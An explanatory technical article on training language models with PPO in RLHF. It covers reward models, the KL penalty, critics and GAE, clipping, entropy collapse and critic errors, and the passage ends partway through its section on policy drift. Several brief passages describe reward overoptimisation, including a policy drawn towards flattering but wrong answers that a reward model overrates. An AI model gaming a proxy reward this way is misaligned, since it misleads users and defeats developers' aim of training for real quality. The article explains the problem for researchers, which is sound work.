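# Value overestimation, policy drift and entropy collapse in RLHF with PPO

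## How PPO trains a language model on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses, as well as on example responses for it to imitate. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on the example responses. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last stage. PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman et al. published in 2017.

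In a PPO run, the reward can climb for hundreds of updates before the responses degenerate, sometimes within a few dozen more. Researchers attribute this failure to three quantities: the prediction of future reward used in each update, which can be too high; the distance between the model in training and the model it started from; and the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. All three come from the same training step, which this section explains in order.

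### Sampling and scoring

A PPO run keeps four networks in memory. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model the policy started from. The reward model, $R$, scores finished responses. The critic, or value model, $V_\phi$, takes a partly written response and predicts how much reward is still to come.

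Each training step begins with the policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the standard translation into reinforcement learning terms in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token, $y_t$, and an episode is one response, which ends at an end-of-sequence token or a length limit. The next state is the current state with $y_t$ appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

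Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report their training settings in unusual detail in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with 64 prompts per batch, one response per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. Generating the responses took more than 95% of the training time.

The reward model then gives each complete response a single number. It learned to do so from pairs in which annotators chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, by minimising

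$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, so the scores have no natural zero; Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. The labels themselves are noisy. In the same project the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal a proxy objective at best, and this is why overoptimisation is possible: the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for gets worse.

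### The KL penalty

Against overoptimisation, Ouyang and colleagues charged the policy a small fee at every token for departing from the reference policy. With $T$ the number of tokens in the response, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y).$$

The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, and the fee applies throughout. Adding up the fees over a response gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the whole response. The average of that log ratio, over responses the policy itself writes, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The quantity that training tries to maximise is therefore

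$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Ivison and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 when they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, reasoning that a better reward model is harder to overoptimise. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty on a hypothetical 200-token response would be 200 × 0.05 × log 1.1, or about 0.95 points of reward, if each token were 10% more likely under the policy than under the reference.

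The penalty on a single token is negative when the policy gives that token less probability than the reference model does, but the average over the policy's samples is never negative. Because this average accumulates with each token, the total penalty tends to be larger for longer responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), a paper on training models to reason with PPO, warns that this could discourage long reasoning.

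### The critic and the advantage

A score of 0.7 means little by itself. The update needs to know whether 0.7 is better or worse than this policy usually gets from this prompt, and the critic supplies the comparison. For each position it predicts the return $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, and it learns by regression, minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2.$$

The reward $r_t$ already includes the KL penalty, so, as Lambert points out, the critic predicts reward minus that penalty. He also explains why these sums have no discount factor. Discounting makes near rewards count for more than distant ones, which suits a robot or a game, but in RLHF the score applies to the response as a whole, so there is no reason to give early tokens less credit.

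Ouyang et al. and Ivison et al. both initialised the critic from the reward model. This choice is natural but slightly odd, since the reward model has only scored finished responses and the critic must score partial ones.

The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better a sampled token turned out than the critic had predicted. Its sign decides whether the update makes the token more or less likely. The simplest version is $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, which rests on one sampled response and is therefore noisy. At the other extreme, one can look a single token ahead and let the critic stand in for everything after it:

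$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

with the value after the final token set to 0. This is much less noisy, but any error in the critic goes straight into the result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the usual compromise, GAE, which sums these one-step errors with weights that shrink geometrically:

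$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ survives. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and the sum collapses to $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$. An invented three-token response with a final score of 1 and no KL fee shows the difference:

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 0 | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 0.95 | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 1 |
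|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the update would make the second token less likely because the critic's prediction dropped after it, even though the response's reward turned out to be higher than any of the critic's predictions. Higher values of $\lambda$ correct this.

They repair it only over short distances, though. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$, which Ivison and colleagues also used. At that value, the final score enters the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Early tokens in a long response therefore get nearly all of their signal from the critic's predictions, whether or not those are right.

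GAE can also change the critic's training target. In the implementation Lambert prints, the target is $\hat A_t$ plus the critic's existing prediction, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 the critic partly trains on its own output. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* avoids this by using the plain return $G_t$ as the target, which is noisier.

The critic must also keep up with a policy that changes at every step. Ivison and colleagues tried to save time by sampling 512 responses at once and training on them in groups of 64. When they computed the critic's predictions for all 512 at the start, as most implementations do, training became severely unstable. They found that the critic's loss was not converging fast enough to give the policy reliable advantages. Recomputing the predictions before each group of 64 stopped the instability.

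### The clipped update

With advantages in hand, the optimiser changes the policy's weights. PPO allows several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first of them the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

tracks how far each sampled token's probability has moved since sampling. PPO maximises

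$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ inside the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and beyond that the objective is flat. If its advantage is negative, the flat part begins below 0.08. When the probability has moved the wrong way, for instance down to 0.07 for a token with positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient pushes it back.

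Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) write in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the range, but it does not prevent the ratio from leaving. A token past the edge stops contributing to the gradient, but the other tokens in the batch still change the weights it shares with them, so its probability may keep changing. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy that the new one must stay within.

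The critic also takes a gradient step on the same batch, often through a single loss that combines the policy's loss with the critic's. Ivison and colleagues weighted the critic's loss at 0.1. The policy then generates responses to the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

### Two distances

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain how much the policy changes, and they are easy to confuse. Clipping limits change relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is reset to the current policy with every batch, while the KL penalty limits drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed. In their appendix, for example, Ivison and colleagues write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator of the clipped ratio, where PPO has $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

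Small updates can add up to a large change in the policy, even when each one stays within the clipping range. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.01 and each update raises that probability by 20%, the point beyond which clipping removes the incentive for a larger increase. After 25 updates, the probability is about 0.95. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, training took about 900 gradient steps to converge.

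Clipping often has no effect. On the first gradient step after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model and every ratio equals 1, so a run that takes only one step per batch never reaches the flat region. Lambert notes that many language model runs work this way, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. Ivison and colleagues chose settings that amount to one step per batch because repeated passes over the same responses destabilised training. Lambert reports that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, an open model, instead used four update iterations per batch, while the 405-billion version used one, again for stability.

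### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Nothing in the clipped objective mentions the spread of the output distribution. The usual measure of it is the entropy at a given state,

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and training logs report its average over the positions in a batch. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. At 99 to 1 the figure is 0.06, and the less likely token turns up once in a hundred samples. PPO learns only from tokens that the policy samples, so a policy with very low entropy receives almost no information about alternatives. Some fall in entropy is what learning looks like, since the policy should become surer of good continuations. The trouble begins when it falls too early.

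The KL divergence has a direction, and the direction affects how much of this narrowing it registers. The reverse KL in the penalty averages over what the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, swaps the two policies and averages over responses sampled from the reference. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with probability 0.25 under the reference, and the policy comes to favour one of them. When the policy gives that response probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the reverse KL is 1.22 and the forward KL is 2.08. When the others drop to 0.0001 each, the reverse KL rises only to 1.38, close to its maximum of log 4, because it averages over the policy's own samples, where those responses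 now hardly appear. The forward KL rises to 5.52 and has no upper bound.

Implementers use the reverse KL divergence largely because it is convenient. The policy has already produced the samples, so the reference model only has to compute the probabilities of the same text.

### Training without a critic, or without a reward model

Much of the recent evidence on these failures comes from a different kind of training. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic now dominate practice. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

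$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. If two of eight responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal for that prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but its standard form puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

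The source of the reward is a separate choice. A verifiable reward comes from a rule, such as whether a final answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, so it needs no reward model. Critic-free methods and verifiable rewards are often used together, but they don't have to be. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* trains a reasoning model with PPO and a critic. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models also turn off the KL penalty.

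These differences limit what results from one setting can show about the other. GRPO has no critic, so experiments with it provide no evidence about value overestimation. They provide a good deal of evidence about entropy, because the clipped policy update is nearly the same in both settings. Their results on drift need more careful interpretation, because without a KL penalty nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a rule that checks answers offers fewer opportunities for overoptimisation than a learned reward model does.

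### The three failures

Value overestimation occurs when the critic predicts more reward from a given point than the current policy would obtain on average. Policy drift, also called distributional drift, is the accumulated shift of the policy's distribution away from the reference policy. Entropy collapse is a drop in the policy's entropy that ends exploration before the policy reaches the reward it could have attained.

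*SAFE* (Maity, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a modified PPO and tests it on a 3-billion-parameter model. Maity describes value overestimation, policy drift and entropy collapse as interacting causes of instability in long runs. He says such instabilities often appear only after hundreds or thousands of steps, and that a policy can stay within acceptable KL bounds while it becomes steadily more deterministic or its value estimates become unstable.

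## How the critic misjudges expected reward

Value overestimation has been studied for longer than policy drift or entropy collapse, but mostly in algorithms that choose actions by comparing value estimates. Although PPO does not choose tokens this way, its critic can still be badly wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 document several kinds of critic error, few of which are overestimation in the strict sense.

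### Why a maximum inflates values

Q-learning learns an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It trains each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate at the next state. Thrun and Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that this maximum is biased upwards whenever the estimates are noisy. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.54, because the maximum selects the action whose value is most overestimated. This overestimate becomes part of the training target for the previous state.

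Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. If the first set overrates an action by chance, the second is not biased towards overrating it too. In 2018 Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed that overestimation also affects methods that train a policy to raise the critic's output, since the policy then moves towards whatever the critic overrates. They trained two critics and used the smaller prediction as the target. With two independent errors like those above, the smaller one averages about −0.56, so the target tends to be too low. They accepted this because a policy tends to avoid actions that the critic undervalues, which keeps the error from spreading.

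PPO's critic predicts one value for a partly written response, without comparing possible next tokens, and no gradient runs from its output into the policy. Yang and colleagues found no work on language models that trains the policy by backpropagating through the critic, which they attribute to the computational demands of doing so through a network that large. The classical argument for overestimation relies on such comparisons or gradients, so it gives no direct reason to expect the predictions of PPO's critic to be too high.

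### What could make PPO's critic too high

The critic is trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when it predicts the average return. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for language models that a critic trained on complete returns, with enough data and capacity, would converge to the expected return under the policy that wrote the responses. Any lasting overestimate therefore means that at least one of these conditions does not hold.

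A critic can temporarily fall behind a changing policy (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *LE CRITIQUE*), and this lag may explain some overestimation, but only when expected return is falling. When the policy is improving, lag causes underestimation. If the success rate on a prompt has risen from 0.30 to 0.35 and the critic still predicts 0.30, its estimate is 0.05 too low. Expected return would fall once responses begin to degenerate. In RLHF, the critic predicts the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, so expected return could also fall while the score is still rising, if the penalty grows faster.

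Bootstrapping can also prolong the critic's errors. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's training target includes its own later predictions. If 100 predictions remain and each is 0.1 too high, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ the target is about 0.099 too high, because the final reward makes up only 0.6% of it. The correction therefore takes many updates to spread back from the end of the response. Yang and colleagues note that value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines bootstrapping with neural networks and data from a different policy, though PPO mostly avoids the last of these by sampling fresh responses. A critic that starts 0.1 too low takes just as long to correct, so bootstrapping does not favour overestimation.

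Initialisation can also make the critic's predictions too high or too low. A new output layer with random weights may predict values that no response could earn, and a critic copied from a reward model starts with weights trained for a different task.

An inflated reward model is a separate problem from the three causes of value overestimation. If the reward model gives 0.9 to flattering but wrong answers that people would rate at 0.4, a critic that predicts 0.9 correctly predicts the reward the policy will get. Lowering that prediction would make the critic less accurate and leave the policy's incentive to produce those answers in place. A better critic cannot correct such reward model errors, which are especially common on text unlike the reward model's training data.

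### What a wrong prediction does to the update

An overestimate can push a token's probability up or down, depending on where it occurs and on the value of $\lambda$. In an invented example, a three-token response earns a final reward of 0.4, and the policy would average 0.4 from every point in it. No token changes the expected reward, so every correct advantage is 0. The critic instead predicts 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.9.

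| Token | Prediction before it | Critic's error | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 1 | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 0.95 | $\hat A_t$ at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At $\lambda = 1$ each advantage is simply the critic's error with its sign reversed. An overestimate of the current state makes the outcome look disappointing, so the update lowers the probability of the token that follows. At $\lambda = 0$ the second token gets an advantage of 0.4 because it led to a state that the critic overrates. Writing $e_t$ for the critic's error before token $t$, the amount it adds to the advantage is

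$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e_{t+l}.$$

The first term is always there. The sum, through which later overestimates reward the tokens leading to them, vanishes only at $\lambda = 1$.

In the table, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives nearly the same result as $\lambda = 1$ only because the response is so short. Suppose instead that the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there for 100 tokens before the final reward of 0.4 arrives. The reward is 0.5 below the prediction, but that shortfall has a weight of only about 0.006 in the advantage of the token before the jump, which comes to about 0.4 − 0.006 × 0.5, or 0.397.

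A value of $\lambda$ below 1 therefore reintroduces a mild form of the selection problem in Q-learning, since the policy learns to write more of whatever the critic overrates. PPO has a safeguard that Q-learning lacks, because sampling more of that text also yields actual rewards for it, which should lower the critic's prediction. Whether this happens quickly enough depends on how much weight the critic's target gives those rewards.

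Critic errors do even less damage at $\lambda = 1$, because the critic's estimate is then subtracted as a number that does not depend on the sampled token. This leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, however wrong the estimate is. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this guarantee. Because a real batch is finite, critic errors still add noise to each update. When PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, they can also change which tokens reach the clipping limit.

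Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. At $\lambda = 1$, this removes the effect of any overestimate that is the same everywhere. If every prediction in the table were 0.3 higher, the advantages would fall to −0.1, −0.4 and −0.8, but subtracting the mean would give 0.33, 0.03 and −0.37 with or without the overestimate. Normalisation cannot remove an error that varies between prompts or between positions in a response. When $\lambda$ is below 1, it does not fully remove a constant error either. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an overestimate of 0.3 everywhere lowers the advantage by 0.3 at the last token but by only about 0.002 at a token 100 positions earlier, so the final tokens' advantages are still too low after normalisation.

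### A critic that starts too low

The best-documented failure of a PPO critic in language model training starts with the critic underestimating expected reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. A rule checked the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if not. They set the KL coefficient to 0, reasoning that a policy cannot exploit such a rule the way it can exploit a reward model. When they used the usual RLHF settings, initialising the critic from a reward model and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, accuracy fell from the start of training and the responses became much shorter.

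The rule scored only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for earlier tokens. They traced this to the reward model, which had learned to score only complete responses. It gives a partial response a low score because the text is unfinished, and the score rises as the response nears completion. A critic that starts from the reward model's weights does the same. GAE adds each later rise in value to a token's advantage, so earlier tokens, which have more rises ahead of them, get higher advantages.

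Suppose the critic's prediction rises by 0.01 with every token until it is correct at the end, although the true expected reward is constant. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end gets an advantage of 0.01 / (1 − 0.95), or 0.2, solely because of its position. A token with five positions still to come gets about 0.045, and the last gets 0 on average. Early tokens would still have higher advantages than late ones after normalisation. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy learns to favour early tokens in general and so produces shorter responses.

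*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT? Value Optimization Holds the Secret* proposes two changes, together called VC-PPO. One of them, value pretraining, freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on their complete returns before any policy update. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which the paper interprets as the critic finding the right range, and then more slowly as it learned which tokens matter. After pretraining, the advantages depended less on position and the responses stopped collapsing. Accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% after 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. The paper suggests that overfitting may explain the drop.

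Their other change, decoupled GAE, uses one $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and another for the critic's targets. With both at 0.95, the final reward has almost no influence on the critic's targets early in a response of thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore set the critic's $\lambda$ to 1, so that every position trains on the actual outcome, and kept the policy's below 1 to reduce noise. They compared the variants with a context limit of 8,000 tokens:

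| Method | AIME, one attempt (%) | AIME, at least one success in 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

The gap between 5.6 and 41.9 is strong evidence that the critic caused the failure, since the policy's reward and training data stayed the same. The separate effects of the two changes are harder to determine, partly because the comparison includes no run with decoupled GAE alone. The run without decoupling also has the same AIME scores as a run in another of the paper's experiments, in which both coefficients were 1. If these are the same run, the increase from 29.4 to 41.9 shows the benefit of less noisy advantages for the policy and provides little evidence about the critic's targets, while the increase from 5.6 to 29.4 combines the effects of pretraining and a higher $\lambda$.

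The result comes from experiments with verifiable rewards and very long responses. Ivison and colleagues initialised their critic the same way, but their responses were much shorter and they kept a KL penalty. The same mismatch should exist in their setup, since it comes from how reward models learn, but these experiments did not measure its size in ordinary RLHF.

### Random starting values and interrupted episodes

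A critic with a new, random output layer has no learned preference for finished text, but its errors can be much larger. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate apps on cloud-hosted Android phones. Another language model judged whether the agent had succeeded at each of eight tasks, so returns lay between 0 and 1. With a randomly initialised critic and no preparation, the policy collapsed immediately. The paper attributes this to the critic's initial predictions, which could fall outside that range and make the first advantages meaningless.

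Training only the critic for the first 30 steps prevented the collapse. Setting the critic's output bias to 0.1, with no random variation around it, also prevented it and took much less compute. The policy learned faster this way, since it could begin to improve at once. Because the tasks were chosen for a low but non-zero initial success rate, 0.1 was probably a fair first guess at the expected reward. The paper still recommends the warm-up as protection against a bad guess.

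The same experiments include a rare test of optimistic against pessimistic value estimates. Some episodes ended early because of a crash or another outside cause, so their final outcome was unknown. According to the theory behind GAE, the critic's prediction for the next state should fill the gap. Beechey and colleagues found that the pessimistic alternative, assuming a future value of 0, led to faster learning and a higher final success rate. They suggest that a predictable downward bias may be safer than an unreliable prediction.

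This is consistent with harmful overestimation at the point of interruption but doesn't establish it, because Beechey and colleagues did not compare the critic's predictions with the rewards the agent would have gone on to earn. Noisy predictions that were right on average could have produced the same result.

### A critic that misses what happens within a response

A critic can predict a response's average reward quite well and still fail to detect where the response went wrong. To check for this, Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the expected reward at intermediate points independently of the critic. They stopped each of 64 responses at 19 points, sampled 128 to 256 continuations from the same policy at each point, and counted how often these reached the correct answer. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with PPO on mathematics problems,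 with a verifiable reward, no KL penalty and $\lambda = 1$.

The sampled success rates often changed sharply from one point in a response to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved. Li and colleagues call this value flattening, and they found it in both correct and incorrect responses and at different stages of training. As training went on, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. A flat critic's predictions are too low after the policy has found the key step and too high after it has made a fatal mistake, so flattening produces local overestimates even when the predictions are not too high overall.

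The authors offer two explanations. With $\lambda = 1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end, every position in a response has the same target. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the response, the critic's average squared error on that response equals

$$(\bar v-R)^2+\operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T).$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalises any variation within a response. For a successful response with $R = 1$, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. Three predictions of 0.5 give a lower loss of 0.25, even if the chance of success rose during the response.

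The identity is exact, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Across many responses, prefixes with a better chance of success are followed by a reward of 1 more often, so the critic lowers its loss by giving them higher values. Wang and colleagues' derivation implies that the true values still minimise the expected loss. The variance term can dominate only when the critic has too little data or cannot easily distinguish prefixes.

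The other explanation, which addresses the second possibility, is that neighbouring states in a language model are very similar. They differ by one token out of hundreds or thousands, and Li and colleagues found that the critic's internal representations of them and the resulting gradients are nearly the same. Training on every token therefore repeats almost the same update many times and pulls nearby predictions together. In a separate experiment on FrozenLake, a simple grid game with known true values, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

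The proposed remedy, SP3O, changes only the positions in a response where the critic trains. It applies the critic's loss at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with an extra point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. Compared with standard PPO, this reduced the squared error in the critic's within-response profile by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.60% to 45.57% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.50% to 50.51% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

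The placement of these points matters more than their small number. Three randomly placed points gave 36.59%, slightly worse than training on every token, even though they also restrict the variance penalty to three predictions. Performance was good with three to eight well-spaced points but fell back towards that of ordinary PPO with 16 or 64. These results suggest that redundant updates are more likely than the variance penalty to be the main cause. Removing the extra point near the end raised the share of repetitive outputs from 1.12% to 18.33%.

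Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the chance of success for an 8-billion-parameter model. Using 128 continuations at each of nine points per response, they found agreement in 50.34% of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is about as good as random guessing. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The sampled success rate fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Unless that prediction was already close to 0, it was far too high after the mistake.

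At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the advantages of two consecutive tokens equals the change in the critic's prediction between them. When the change in the critic's prediction has the wrong sign, the token that deserves less credit gets more.

To improve this, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the critic around changes in value. With a reward of either 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives

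$$\operatorname{logit}V(s_{t+1})-\operatorname{logit}V(s_t)=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)},$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If success is currently as likely as failure, and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.67. In TPPO the critic outputs one such change per token, adds up the changes so far and converts the sum back to a probability. It trains on the final outcome alone and needs no extra samples.

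The new critic design raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The critic itself improved less. When different critics were trained on the same fixed policy, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.71% of cases, against 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss function. The gap was wider during full training runs, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. The signs of the advantages also matched the sampled reference more often, by 15.3 to 19.9 points. Better overall predictions may therefore explain more of the benefit than better tracking from step to step.

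### Helping the critic, or relying on it less

Much of the critic's difficulty comes from the task itself. To evaluate a half-finished Sudoku, the critic has to determine whether the entries so far fit a complete solution, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy does not receive, such as the solved grid or the correct answer, and called the result a privileged value function. At $\lambda = 1$, the extra information does not bias the policy's expected gradient as long as it does not depend on the token being evaluated. The critic can therefore use a reference answer without introducing bias, but not the later part of the same response, which depends on that token.

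The idea was tested with a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems, program prediction and Sudoku. The privileged critic predicted returns better than an ordinary one in every experiment and led to higher rewards, with the largest gain on Sudoku. For program prediction, its extra input was only the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, without the answer. The same kind of input could in principle work in RLHF, where prompts rarely have a single correct answer, but the experiments covered only tasks with checkable outcomes.

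Their other method, TETHER, limits the harm that a poor critic can do. It replaces the critic's prediction with

$$(1-\rho)\,b+\rho\,V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $b$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and then follows whichever mixture best predicted the returns in earlier batches. The policy thus relies on the critic only as far as the critic has proved useful. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks in the comparison. On Sudoku it still fell short of the plain group average, even though $\rho$ ended up higher there than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic became good eventually, and that an ordinary run never recovers from the bad updates it makes before then.

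They also found that $\lambda = 1$ is not necessarily best for the policy. Lowering it to 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards. At that value, about 40% of the final reward still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token response. Yuan and colleagues had similarly scored 41.9% on AIME with $\lambda = 0.99$, against 29.4% with $\lambda = 1$. Relying a little on the critic reduces noise more than it adds bias, but how much reliance is safe depends on the length of the response.

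### How much of this is overestimation

None of these experiments shows a PPO critic overestimating returns on average over a long run, and most of their measures could not have detected it. Li and colleagues subtracted each response's average before measuring the error within it, which removes any constant overestimate. Venkatraman and colleagues measured explained variance, which is also unaffected by a constant offset. Wang and colleagues reported the direction of changes and the absolute size of errors, neither of which shows whether predictions are mostly too high or too low. The most direct measure would be the average signed difference between the critic's predictions and sampled returns, taken at regular intervals during training.

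The critic's error varies in direction in the cases where the direction is known. The critic that Yuan and colleagues studied predicted too little reward at early positions, while a flat critic predicts too much only after something has gone wrong. One remedy is to take the minimum over several critics, as Fujimoto and colleagues did and as SAFE does in a softer form. This lowers predictions, so it would help after a fatal mistake, but it would not correct a critic that already scores unfinished text too low and could make that error worse.

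The evidence also comes from a narrow range of settings. Yuan et al., Li et al. and Wang et al. all used verifiable rewards and a KL coefficient of 0. In RLHF, the critic must predict a learned score minus a KL penalty that changes with the policy, and no comparable set of Monte Carlo measurements exists for that case.

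## How the policy moves away from its reference

Even a perfectly accurate critic would not keep the policy near its reference. Accurate advantages only make each update move more reliably towards higher reward, and clipping compares each policy only with the previous one. Distance from the reference matters in RLHF because the reward model was trained on text generated by the reference policy or a similar model.

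### How small updates add up

Take again the token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by 20% with every update. Treating all the other tokens as a single alternative gives these KL divergences:

| Updates | Token's probability | KL from the previous policy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.009 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 4.21 |

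The 25 KL divergences between consecutive policies add up to only 0.25, while the divergence from the reference reaches 4.21. The KL divergence between similar policies is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

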